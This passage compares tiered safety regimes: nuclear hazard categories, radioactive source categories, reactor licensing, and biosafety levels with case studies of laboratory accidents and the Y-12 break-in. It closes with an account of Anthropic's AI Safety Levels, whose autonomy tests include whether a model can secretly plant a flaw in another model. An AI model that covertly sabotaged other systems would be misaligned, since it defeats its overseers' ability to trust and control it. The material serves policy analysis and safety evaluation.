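More hazardous or complex work requires deeper analysis. For many HC-3 facilities, staff can work through a checklist of "what if" questions. A complicated chemical plant may need a study of what happens when each part of the process deviates from its design. HC-2 facilities also need emergency plans for the rest of the site. The biggest change in requirements is at the bottom of the scale, where a facility below HC-3 needs no safety basis under this regulation, so contractors have good reason to dispute a factor of fifty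 in the phosphorus threshold.

### Five categories of radioactive source

Hospitals, factories and oil companies use radioactive sources that are small enough to carry, often sealed in metal capsules. The IAEA sorts them with a single ratio. $A$ is the source's activity, measured in terabecquerels (TBq, a trillion radioactive decays per second). $D$ is the activity of the same substance that could cause severe injury if nobody had it under control. It covers both a person exposed to the bare source and people exposed after the material has spread. IAEA's *Categorization of Radioactive Sources* of 2005 uses $A/D$ to define five categories:

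| Category | $A/D$ | Typical uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Sterilising food and equipment, radiotherapy machines |
| 2 | 10 to 1,000 | Industrial radiography (X-ray-like pictures of welds) |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | High-activity industrial gauges, instruments lowered into oil wells |
| 4 | 0.01 to 1 | Bone-density scanners, devices that remove static electricity |
| 5 | Below 0.01, but above exempt amounts | Some laboratory instruments, sources for checking PET scanners |

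A few minutes next to an unshielded Category 1 source could kill someone. The ratio makes very different substances comparable. $D$ is 0.03 TBq for cobalt-60 and 0.1 TBq for caesium-137, so the same activity gives a ratio more than three times as high for cobalt-60.

The IAEA first ranks sources by the ratio $A/D$, then adjusts the ranking for other factors, such as a source's chemical form, its shielding and past accidents. A typical generator that makes electricity from the heat of strontium-90 has an $A/D$ of 740, which would put it in Category 2, but the IAEA recommends Category 1. It acknowledges that these adjustments are subjective and that the category boundaries also rest largely on international consensus. It advises countries not to subdivide the categories, because that would suggest more precision than the method has.

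The ratio also leaves out some kinds of harm. $D$ is based on severe effects, such as burns and radiation sickness, that appear above a certain dose. The IAEA did not count the cost of cleaning up after someone disperses a source, because this cost varies between countries. A source that ranks fairly low could therefore still be very expensive for a city to clean up.

### The sum of fractions

American security rules for Categories 1 and 2 use limits that match the IAEA's. NRC's *Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2 Quantities of Radioactive Material*, in its 2015 text, starts Category 2 at 0.3 TBq for cobalt-60 and 1 TBq for caesium-137, which is ten times $D$ in each case. Suppose a company keeps 0.2 TBq of cobalt-60 and 0.5 TBq of caesium-137 in one locked room. Each source is below its own limit, but the company has to divide each by its limit and add the fractions:

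$$\frac{0.2}{0.3} + \frac{0.5}{1} = 0.67 + 0.50 = 1.17$$

The total is at least 1, so the room holds a Category 2 quantity. The IAEA's formula gives the same result, because the two values of $A/D$, 6.7 and 5, add up to more than 10.

The cobalt uses two-thirds of the allowance, so the amount of caesium can be at most a third of its own limit. As with the formula for special nuclear material, keeping each substance just under its own limit does not keep the combined total within the allowance.

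The NRC adds sources together only if someone could reach them all by breaking through a single physical barrier. If the company locks the caesium in a separate store, the two sources are counted separately. Under the broader rule for plutonium and enriched uranium, a company counts everything on the site. Decay also lowers the total. Cobalt-60 loses half its activity in a little over five years, so after about two years the total would fall to 0.99 and the room would no longer be in Category 2.

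The result determines how closely the company must guard the room. At Category 2 and above, the NRC requires background checks, including fingerprinting, for anyone with unsupervised access. The company must also set up a security zone, watch for intruders and coordinate with the local police. Many of the extra duties in Category 1 concern transport. A control centre must track road shipments around the clock, and the shipper must report a missing load within one hour of establishing that it is missing, compared with four hours for Category 2.

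### Lighter rules for small reactors

NRC also licenses reactors, and a small one can release far less than a large one. A 1-megawatt university reactor produces about a three-thousandth as much heat as a large power reactor and builds up radioactive waste products proportionally more slowly. In the Atomic Energy Act, Congress tells NRC to impose on research reactors only the "minimum amount of regulation" compatible with safety and security. DOE also distinguishes reactors by size at its own sites, and puts those below 20 megawatts in HC-2.

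Officials plan for sheltering or evacuation within about 10 miles of a large American power reactor, and for contaminated food and water within about 50 miles. These distances are nearly the same for every large plant. Under a rule the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in November 2023, small modular reactors and non-power facilities can instead use an emergency planning zone based on the accidents they could have. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, calls this approach "consequence oriented".

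The zone covers the area where people might receive more than 1 rem over four days, the dose at which the Environmental Protection Agency begins to recommend sheltering or evacuation. If the zone lies entirely within the site, the operator doesn't need a dedicated emergency plan for the neighbours. Unlike DOE's hazard categories, the zone's size depends on how likely each accident is. An operator can therefore get a smaller zone by showing either that a bad accident is improbable or that its reactor contains little radioactive material to release.

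### Part 53

NRC's older licensing rules, Part 50 of 1956 and Part 52 of 1989, were written for reactors cooled by ordinary water. Developers of reactors cooled by gas, molten salt or liquid metal had to ask for exemptions from requirements that made no sense for their designs. In 2019 Congress told NRC to write rules for any reactor technology. NRC (2026) announced those rules, Part 53, on 25 March 2026, almost two years before the deadline. Part 53, published as *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026), took effect on 29 April. Developers can use it or apply under the older rules.

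Part 53 sets goals for the whole plant and leaves the developer to choose the means. The developer works out what the plant must do to meet the goals, such as removing heat after shutdown, and then which equipment, staff actions and programmes will do it. The developer must analyse two groups of accidents:

- Design-basis accidents are the ones the plant's main safety equipment has to withstand. The analysis assumes that the accident happens, however unlikely it is, and checks the dose against a reference value of 25 rem.
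- Other licensing-basis events include rarer and more complicated sequences. Here the developer estimates frequencies as well as consequences and combines them into overall measures of risk.

For the second group, the developer proposes both the risk measures and their targets. eCFR's *Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires targets that are "acceptable to" the NRC but gives no number. It also requires defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection so that no single failure leads to disaster.

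The estimates usually come from a probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts list the events that could start an accident, estimate how often each would occur, and work out which safety systems would have to fail for an accident to follow. K&L Gates notes that this kind of assessment was largely a supplement under the older rules but is central to Part 53. It helps determine which equipment has to meet the strictest standards and how the plant prepares for emergencies and plans its security. A developer can also use analysis to justify a smaller operating staff.

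### The 2025 executive order

President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025 told NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and to license reactors faster. NRC was already well into writing Part 53, but the order seems to have affected the final text. The draft would have required operators to keep the public's exposure to radioactive releases "as low as is reasonably achievable", even below the legal limits. The order told NRC to reconsider that principle, and NRC left it out of the final rule, saying that its general radiation standards are enough, although the order tells it to reconsider those too.

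Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes the first major reactor rule change that NRC completed under the order, in October 2026. Developers can now support an application with analyses and test data from demonstration reactors that DOE or the military authorised. They must still show that the commercial plant meets NRC's requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The order goes further and says that NRC should not revisit risks that the other departments have already addressed.

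In November NRC also narrowed the work of its independent committee of reactor safety experts. Under the new rule, described in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), the committee concentrates on safety-significant issues, including those involving "truly novel or noteworthy" technology. This applies the graded approach to reviewers' time. It makes sense if NRC can recognise which designs are novel in ways that matter for safety, but an independent committee is useful partly because it notices problems in what the regulator had considered routine.

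Larger changes appear to have still been proposals in early December 2026. In May, NRC proposed a separate set of rules, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similar risks. In July, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reported on a 553-page licensing proposal. In September, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) described changes that would apply to existing plants as well as new ones.

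### Can regulators rely on estimates of rare accidents?

A probabilistic estimate can be badly wrong even when every number in it looks reasonable. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in ten years and has two backup pumps, each of which fails once in every hundred times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in 10,000 times, and the plant loses cooling once in 100,000 years. But if a tenth of pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood, both fail about once in 1,000 times, and the plant loses cooling about once in 10,000 years. A reactor's operating record can't show which estimate is right, because no reactor will run long enough.

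If the regulator has relaxed its requirements based on the first estimate, people have less protection than it intended. Several people who commented on the draft of Part 53 raised versions of this problem, according to NRC's published responses. One argued that sorting accidents by very low frequencies is arbitrary, because such frequencies lie outside human experience and cannot be verified. The same person wanted more use of risk assessment overall, but without sharp boundaries between groups. Another objected that the rule sets no acceptable frequency, and suggested one in 10,000 alongside the 25 rem dose. Others thought 25 rem was far too high and asked for 10 or 5.

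NRC replied that safety under Part 53 doesn't rest on any single criterion. It treats 25 rem as a reference value for designing safety features, not as an acceptable dose for the public. The analysis of design-basis accidents doesn't depend on frequency, so a developer cannot avoid it by calling an accident improbable. Defence in depth also applies. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) supports risk measures but likewise accepts that they cannot show adequate protection alone. It argues that they can contribute to that finding alongside other safety limits.

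This is a good answer to the claim that a single optimistic number could get an unsafe reactor licensed, but it works less well against an error that affects several layers at once. Under Part 53, the same risk assessment can influence the choice of safety equipment, the emergency plan and the security plan, so all three could be too weak if the analysts overlook the flood. NRC also left the complaint that low frequencies can't be verified largely unanswered, responding that its event categories follow an industry method it had already endorsed.

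A regulator that ignored probability and classified every reactor by its unmitigated consequences would give no credit for a design that makes accidents much rarer, so developers would have less reason to build one. DOE avoids much of this problem by ignoring safeguards when it sets a facility's category but counting them when it decides whether the facility may operate.

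## What accidents and breaches show about tiered protection

Investigators have learned a good deal from laboratory accidents about how containment fails, but much less about how far each biosafety tier reduces the risk. These accidents happen every week, so they ought to be better evidence of whether stricter tiers protect people than serious reactor accidents, which are too rare to show whose estimates were right.

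### Infections and releases on record

American organisations must immediately report any loss, theft or "release" of a select agent. A release includes exposing a worker as well as letting the agent out of its primary containment, so a bite from an infected animal and a spill outside a safety cabinet both count. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases, none of which made anyone ill. It also received nine reports of losses and none of thefts. One of the lost samples was found, and the other eight losses were record-keeping problems.

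US laboratories reported 639 releases from 2004 to 2010, 11 of which involved infections, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. None of the infected workers died or infected anyone else. About 10,600 people had access to select agents in 2010. If that number was similar throughout the period, there was roughly one infection a year for every 6,800 workers.

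Most of the 2024 reports (190 of 273) came from unregistered organisations, which are outside the select agent rules' strict controls and are typically hospital or public health laboratories. They accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical monitoring or treatment. Many of these people had probably handled a patient's sample under ordinary precautions before anyone knew what was in it. Nobody has counted the unregistered laboratories that handle such samples, so it is impossible to say whether their staff run a higher risk than staff at registered ones.

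Canada has a national reporting system, which makes incident rates easier to calculate. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) reports 40 exposure incidents that year, or 3.8 per 100 licences, with two suspected infections. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine infections over six years. Six involved *Salmonella* or *E. coli*, which laboratories usually handle at the second of the four levels, and most of the people infected had years of experience.

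The largest recent count, cited in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, includes 309 infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. Procedural errors by staff contributed to 69%. RG3 agents accounted for three-quarters of the escapes and RG4 agents for only about 7%. That difference could simply reflect where people work, rather than better protection from maximum containment, because the world had only 38 BSL-4 laboratories in 2010 and 2011, while the United States alone had 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories in 2008.

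All these figures depend on people admitting to accidents. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds every earlier list incomplete, partly because the underlying case studies rely on self-reporting. Even CDC has been slow to report. In March 2014, one of its laboratories shipped a mild bird flu virus that staff had accidentally contaminated with deadly H5N1. The receiving laboratory discovered the contamination in May, but CDC's leaders did not hear of it until July, in part because staff CDC later interviewed did not understand the reporting rules.

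An increase in reports may therefore be good news. HHS and USDA, the two departments responsible for the select agent rules, received 83 reports of thefts, losses and releases from February 2003 to the end of 2006. In 2024 alone they received more than three times as many, although fewer people had access to select agents than in 2010. Laboratories have probably become much better at reporting.

### SARS in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing

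The SARS epidemic ended in July 2003, after killing nearly 800 people. Over the next ten months the virus infected six laboratory workers: one at a BSL-3 laboratory in Singapore, one at a BSL-4 laboratory in Taiwan, and four at an institute in Beijing with a BSL-3 laboratory.

In the Singapore case, a student believed he was working with West Nile virus. His sample also contained SARS virus because someone in the laboratory had let the two mix. BSL-3 was suitable for either virus, but it could not protect him from careless handling. The student recovered and infected nobody else.

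In Taipei, a researcher found that waste had leaked inside the transport chamber of a sealed cabinet. He opened the chamber and cleaned up the spill without adequate protection, then flew to a conference in Singapore. He fell ill soon afterwards, but again the virus did not spread further. He had been working at the highest biosafety level, and he was infected because he bypassed the barrier that defined it.

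The Beijing infections were worse and had a different cause. The BSL-3 laboratory was the right tier for the virus, but staff had moved some of it to an ordinary laboratory believing they had inactivated it, without properly checking that the treatment worked. In the spring of 2004 a student caught SARS and infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected several others. There were nine known cases, and the authorities quarantined hundreds of people.

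### Anthrax at CDC

Ten years later CDC made much the same mistake. In June 2014, a scientist in one of its BSL-3 laboratories was helping to test whether a machine that recognises bacteria by their proteins could identify anthrax quickly. The machine was in a BSL-2 laboratory, so the bacteria had to be dead before they left BSL-3.

According to CDC (2014), the scientist then treated the bacteria with acid, using a method that colleagues had developed for *Brucella*. Unlike *Brucella*, the anthrax bacterium forms spores, which are much harder to kill. After ten minutes of treatment, the scientist spread a little of the extract on a plate. Nothing had grown after 24 hours, and the rest of the extract was moved to BSL-2, although the colleagues had recommended waiting 48 hours.

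The scientist meant to sterilise the plates and throw them away, but had trouble opening the steriliser door, so put them back in the incubator. A week later, anthrax was growing on one of them. The CDC concluded that nobody would have discovered the mistake if the door had opened.

In *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, then-CDC director Thomas Frieden told Congress that the agency had recommended antibiotics for 81 staff and later found that only about half could have been exposed. No one fell ill. The extracts that left BSL-3 had spent 24 hours in the chemicals, far longer than the sample on the plate, so the danger was probably very small. It was not zero, because four colonies still grew when CDC tested the 24-hour treatment on 50,000 spores.

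The failure was in the requirements for moving material from BSL-3, which was right for live anthrax, to BSL-2, which was adequate for dead anthrax. The laboratory had no written procedure for proving that this kind of extract contained no live bacteria. It had adopted one in 2006, after sending live anthrax to two other laboratories, but only for DNA samples. Nobody senior had reviewed the experiment either, and a reviewer might have pointed out that a harmless strain would have worked just as well, because the machine can't distinguish between strains.

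The same problem occurred on a larger scale at the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground. CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* reports that Dugway sent samples containing live anthrax spores to 86 laboratories over a decade. Staff had irradiated the samples to kill the spores, but their tests failed to detect the ones that survived.

In Beijing, Atlanta and Utah, people relied on a safeguard before they had shown that it worked. To avoid a similar error, DOE classifies nuclear facilities by the consequences an accident would have without safeguards. But a laboratory cannot keep everything at BSL-3 for ever. It eventually has to decide that a sample is safe, and that decision needs at least as much checking as the original choice of level.

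### Foot-and-mouth disease at Pirbright

On 3 August 2007 British officials confirmed foot-and-mouth, a highly contagious livestock disease, on a farm in Surrey. The strain was not known to be circulating anywhere, but the Institute for Animal Health, a public research centre, and Merial, a vaccine company, were working with it on a shared site at nearby Pirbright. Both worked at Category 4, the strictest British level for animal pathogens.

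Brian Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, could not establish whether the institute or Merial was the source, but considered the drains the most likely route. The institute used small amounts of virus, while Merial had just grown 12,000 litres of it. Merial disinfected its waste with citric acid before releasing it into a pipe leading to a treatment plant shared with the institute. Nobody had tested how well the acid worked on the semi-solid debris from vaccine production. Spratt calculated that even if the acid destroyed 99.99% of the virus in the debris, about a billion infectious units would have entered the drains.

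The pipe was therefore part of the containment, and government inspectors had treated it that way. But it was old and corroded, with misaligned joints and tree roots growing into it. The institute, Merial and the government had been discussing its replacement since 2003 without agreeing on who would pay. Heavy rain in July 2007 may have brought virus to the surface, where construction lorries could have picked it up on their wheels and carried it towards the farm. The institute's own safety officer did not know that Merial expected live virus in the pipe.

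In this case the tier was right, but its requirements had a gap. Laboratories working with human pathogens at the top two levels had to sterilise liquid waste with heat before releasing it, whereas the animal rules allowed chemical disinfection followed by treatment elsewhere. Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007) notes that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) even found that Merial had met its duty to pre-treat its waste. Compliance failed too, because nobody kept the pipe in the condition Category 4 required.

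The environment department, Defra, was poorly placed to insist on repairs because it licensed and inspected the site but also paid for about 65% of the institute's work there. Spratt suggested handing inspection to an independent body such as HSE. HSE later prosecuted The Pirbright Institute, which ran research at the site, on Defra's behalf for other licence breaches that released no virus. The institute was fined £22,000.

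The outbreak reached eight infected premises. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008), a review of the government's response, describes a nationwide ban on moving livestock and a ban on exporting animals and meat. Britain did not regain its official disease-free status until February 2008.

### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee stores most of the US stock of highly enriched uranium, an amount far above the Category I threshold. Its planned security budget for 2012 was about $150 million. Early on 28 July that year, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through three fences and reached the storage building, where they painted slogans and hammered on the wall.

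The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) found that the alarms worked during the Y-12 break-in. One guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Another searched with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose, and missed the intruders even though they were in the picture. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the watchdog group POGO, reports that the first guard arrived 20 minutes after the break-in. He answered a phone call in his vehicle and noticed the activists only when they walked up and surrendered.

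A fixed camera covering that part of the fence had been broken for about six months. The uranium was in the right category, but Y-12 had rated the cameras protecting it too low, as "security significant" rather than "critical", so repairs could wait. Another weapons plant, Pantex, rated its cameras critical, and DOE required work on critical equipment to begin within 24 hours. Y-12 upgraded its cameras to critical within a day of the break-in.

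Most of the failure was in complying with the requirements. Managers received a daily list of broken equipment but never worked out the combined effect of the faults. Federal officials relied heavily on the contractors' assessments of their own performance and regarded Y-12 as one of the best sites in the complex. Money also affected the requirements themselves. The site had left out an extra barrier planned for the building, which some officials attributed to the budget, and the guard contractor had recently cut patrols to save money.

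The activists did not get into the building, so the break-in did not test the last line of defence. It is also unclear how reliable the later tests were. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) confirmed that a knowledge test for Y-12's guards had leaked, with the answers, during the inspection ordered after the break-in. In 2004, the same office had found that two guards saw computer simulations of an exercise in advance.

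### Whether higher tiers have fewer accidents

No good study appears to show that moving the same work to a higher biosafety level lowers the accident rate. Such a study would need the number of accidents and the hours worked at each level, and hardly anyone records the hours. *Zika Virus Infection During Research Vaccine Development* collected published infections from 2011 to 2020 and noted the biosafety level of each laboratory, but it leaves out laboratories that had no infections. Even with the hours, the comparison would be unfair because people at BSL-4 handle more dangerous agents, have more training and are probably more likely to report a torn glove.

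There is little evidence even for individual precautions. *The Biosafety Research Road Map* lists basic questions that need research, such as how often to recertify a safety cabinet, and criticizes biosafety "folklore" that persists because people have always done things that way.

Inspectors can at least check whether laboratories meet the standards for their level. *Assessment of biorisk management systems in high containment laboratories* scored 32 European laboratories against a checklist. On the air-handling barrier, which includes ventilation, the 25 BSL-3 laboratories scored between 0.58 and 1.00, and the seven BSL-4 laboratories between 0.85 and 1.00. The BSL-4 laboratories did somewhat better in this small group, and scores varied widely among the BSL-3 laboratories.

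Pirbright offers close to a before-and-after comparison. In November 2007 a faulty valve at Merial again released live virus into the drains. By then the government had made repairs to the drains a condition of Merial's licence, and this time the virus did not escape. Anderson credits the repairs. But this is only one case, and Spratt thought the old pipe had probably leaked for months or years before the one outbreak, so a second leak might have done no harm even without the repairs. The air filters are better evidence, because HSE found no fault in them and independent tests confirmed that they met the required standard.

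The case for higher levels therefore depends mostly on physics and engineering. A filter that removes nearly all particles will remove viruses even if no one has run a trial of BSL-3. But physics and engineering can't establish whether staff will behave as the level requires, and most of these cases depended on how staff behaved.

### What tiers cost and where the work goes

High-containment laboratories are expensive to run as well as to build, and maintenance is easy to postpone. At Pirbright, the plan to build new laboratories was one reason for delaying repairs to the old pipe. The 2008 *Sixth Report* of the British parliament's Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills concluded that such facilities need stable funding, and noted that the rebuilding had gone well over budget. A facility in a strict tier can be less safe than it looks if its owner can't afford to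 maintain it.

Strict rules also slow people down. Of the 15 applications for new select agent registrations that US regulators considered in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years, two of them in 2019. Regulators approved one of those two, and the applicant withdrew the other. The number of registered organisations has mostly fallen since 2015. This may improve safety, since fewer places hold dangerous agents, but it could also leave fewer laboratories able to help in an outbreak.

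The incentive to stay just below a stricter tier, which leads reactor operators to use fuel enriched to 19.75% when the threshold is 20%, also affects smaller decisions. For example, Y-12's rating of its cameras meant that it did not have to repair them urgently. Such choices need not be dishonest, because when a classification involves judgement, people who will have to pay for the higher tier tend to be persuaded by arguments for the lower one.

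Work can also move to wherever the rules are weaker. In 1978 two teams were racing to make the same protein, human insulin, in bacteria. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard planned to use DNA copied from human cells. NIH's rules treated that as risky, so the group had to travel to a maximum-containment laboratory in England. Genentech and its partners built the gene from chemicals, a method the rules barely restricted, and won the race.

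It is hard to say how often laboratories avoid a regime today, since those that do don't appear in its statistics. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* expects AI to increase the number of "grey zone" actors, such as hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories, who work with dangerous materials at the margins of the usual rules. Making the top tier stricter would not address the risk from these actors.

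### How much a clean record proves

The Federal Select Agent Program reports that since it began in 2003, no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory, and no member of the public has fallen ill from this work. Thousands of people handle these agents every year, so if the tiers were badly designed, one might expect at least one disaster by now.

The select agent programme's safety record leaves out accidents with strains that are excluded from its rules. In 2009 Malcolm Casadaban, a geneticist in Chicago, died of plague after working with a weakened strain that regulators had excluded as too harmless, so his death doesn't count against the programme. The strain was weak because it could not easily take up iron, but Casadaban had an undiagnosed condition that caused iron to build up in his body.

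There is also a statistical objection. Suppose that every year has the same probability $p$ of an escape that makes members of the public ill. The chance of getting through the 22 years from 2003 to 2024 without one is

$$(1-p)^{22}$$

which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.13. The clean record is therefore reasonable evidence against an escape every few years, but it is quite compatible with one every ten or twenty. Ruling out a 1% annual chance with the same confidence would take about 300 clean years. For a virus that could start a pandemic, even 1% a year would be alarming.

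Smaller accidents provide more data. In 2024, 273 releases led to no illness, which suggests that the later layers of protection, such as prompt treatment, work well. But the agents that American laboratories find most often in samples include botulinum toxin and the bacteria that cause tularaemia and brucellosis, none of which spreads easily between people. Experience with them provides little evidence about what would happen after an accident with a pandemic influenza virus.

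Any estimate of the harm from accidents depends mostly on the worst cases. Scientists and governments still disagree about whether COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident. If it did, that accident killed more people than all others on record combined, and decades of figures on needle sticks and spills would have been almost no help in predicting it.

GovAI recommends a central registry of incidents and near misses in AI-assisted biology that would build on the select agent reports. Reports of near misses would give investigators more to learn from than a handful of disasters, but laboratories have less reason to file them if officials treat every report as a failure. Frieden told Congress in 2014 that further reports of accidents at CDC might instead be a sign that its safety culture was improving.

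## AI Safety Levels: a biosafety model tried and revised, 2023 to 2026

On 19 September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary set of rules for limiting catastrophic risk from its own models. It defined catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "loosely" on biosafety levels, but it had no record comparable to the decades of infections and spills that biosafety officers could learn from when they revised their rules. Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since, and several revisions repeat lessons that biosafety officers had already learned.

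### The levels of 2023

| Level | What put a model there | Protection of the weights | Conditions for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no risk of catastrophe, as with a chess program | None | None |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be much help | Security against opportunistic thieves | Published documentation, a usage policy, training the model to refuse harmful requests |
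| ASL-3 | A substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse, or a limited ability to act on its own | Security that criminals and terrorists are unlikely to defeat and that makes theft expensive even for a government | Expert testers try and fail to get dangerous help; software watches for misuse |
| ASL-4 and above | Left for later | Left for later | Left for later |

As with biosafety levels, each level kept the requirements of the one below. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, in ASL-2.

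A model could reach ASL-3 by helping people cause a catastrophe more than search engines and textbooks already did, or by showing early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. To test for the second, Anthropic planned to give models tasks that would take a human expert between two and eight hours, such as secretly planting a flaw in another language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. Anthropic deliberately set a low bar for passing a task because it reasoned that someone could easily improve a model that succeeds one time in ten. A model that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts at a task has about a 52% chance ($1 - 0.93^{10}$) of passing it.

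A model's refusals also did not affect its classification. A model counted as ASL-3 if it had the dangerous ability after someone spent up to 1% of its training cost on bringing that ability out. A thief with that budget could almost certainly train the refusals away. Anthropic in effect classified models by unmitigated consequence, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities.

Like a risk group, a level depended partly on the outside world. If defences against biological attack improved, a model could drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2, much as a new vaccine could move a virus to a lower group. However, Anthropic would not excuse its own model on the ground that other companies' models were just as dangerous, because that could start a "race to the bottom".

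### The promise to pause

Anthropic committed to stop training more powerful models, or delay releasing them, whenever its safeguards fell behind. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of its policy.

To keep the promise, Anthropic had to detect danger before it arrived, even though a model's abilities can grow between tests. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computation. It also aimed to set the warning threshold at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. In the worst case, a model would cross the threshold just after a test and its effective compute would grow fourfold before the next one, to two-thirds of the dangerous amount.

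If a model triggered the warning for the next level before that level's security was ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It reserved the right to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

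The analogy was weakest at the upper levels, because BSL-4 laboratories handle existing viruses, whereas nobody had built an ASL-4 model. The scientists at Asilomar had also graded hazards that did not exist yet, but they could name the experiments. Anthropic compared its task to "building the airplane while flying it" and promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, ASL-5 before an ASL-4 model, and so on.

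### October 2024: separating the model from its safeguards

A footnote in the first policy said that "ASL-3" primarily meant a set of safeguards, as BSL-3 does, but allowed "ASL-3 model" as shorthand. The policy used the shorthand throughout, and its main table assigned levels to models. People make the same mistake with biosafety levels when they talk about "a level 4 virus".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) used separate terms for safeguards and model capabilities. An ASL Standard was now a set of technical and operational measures, while capability thresholds classified models, much as risk groups classify microbes. A model that reached a threshold could require stricter protection of its weights or stricter conditions for use, and one no longer had to be tightened along with the other. American rules for the anthrax bacterium already separated containment from security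 in this way.

The new version also let Anthropic use different safeguards for the same model in different settings, similar to how CDC and NIH had handled HIV. A model open to the public still had to withstand intensive attempts to misuse it, while access controls and monitoring could be enough for vetted users.

Some changes relaxed the policy. The autonomy threshold became a "checkpoint" that led to more testing instead of automatic ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had picked the original threshold while still working out what the threat was, and no longer thought those abilities needed ASL-3. NIH also relaxed its early rules, but only after outside specialists had reviewed what was known about the laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Anthropic's published explanation relies on its own revised judgment. However, Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could significantly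 speed up AI research.

The company also admitted some lapses in the policy's first year. Anthropic (2026), a running log of updates, records that one round of tests finished three days late, and that some tests omitted basic elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. In one field, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had mattered much for safety. It responded to the elicitation gaps by tracking them, but for the other two lapses it changed the rules, extending the interval between tests from three months to six and dropping the sixfold figure. Its reasons were sensible enough, since rushing makes tests worse and nobody could calculate the margin with confidence. But a biosafety committee would normally have included people from outside the institution, who could ask whether the rule or the compliance was at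 fault.

### 2025: ungrouped thresholds and the first use of ASL-3

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before its models reached the one below, after concluding that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might match a specialist's knowledge of virology and still be unable to run a week-long project alone, so a single "level 4" would require both sets of safeguards at once, even though they might be needed years apart. WHO had given up its four fixed levels for a related reason. The number assigned to an organism didn't determine which precautions a particular task required.

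The old promise had been useful, though, because it meant Anthropic would know roughly what the next tier required before building anything that might belong there. Now Anthropic promised only to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards, so it might not have those requirements ready in advance.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which published frameworks in December 2023 and May 2024, graded each field of capability separately from the start. OpenAI's April 2025 version has two main thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Under its first version, OpenAI also gave models credit for safeguards when deciding whether their scores were low enough for release, which ASL-3 did not do. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" for each field and chooses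 protection for model weights separately from limits on use.

On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) narrowed the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand, excluding theft by sophisticated insiders and by employees working for a foreign state. The company argued that weapons-related danger came mainly from large numbers of people finding a way around a model's safeguards, not from the few employees capable of stealing it. That may well be right, but the timing was awkward because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 later that month and had to meet the standard for the first time.

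Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution, although it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A cautious laboratory treats an unfamiliar microbe the same way. The most important new safeguard was classifiers, programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material.

Anthropic (2026), the announcement of version 3.0, presents this episode as the policy's main success. It reports that staff developed better classifiers because the requirement was approaching, and that the whole standard proved feasible at reasonable cost. This is the company's own assessment, but it is specific, and other companies have since built similar classifiers against biological weapons. However, this was only the second level with any real requirements, and, as in biosafety, the later steps are more expensive than the early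 ones.

### Version 3.0: from listed controls to arguments

By early 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to tell whether its models had crossed a threshold. On 10 February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold of being able to do an entry-level researcher's job, but admitted that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that threshold.

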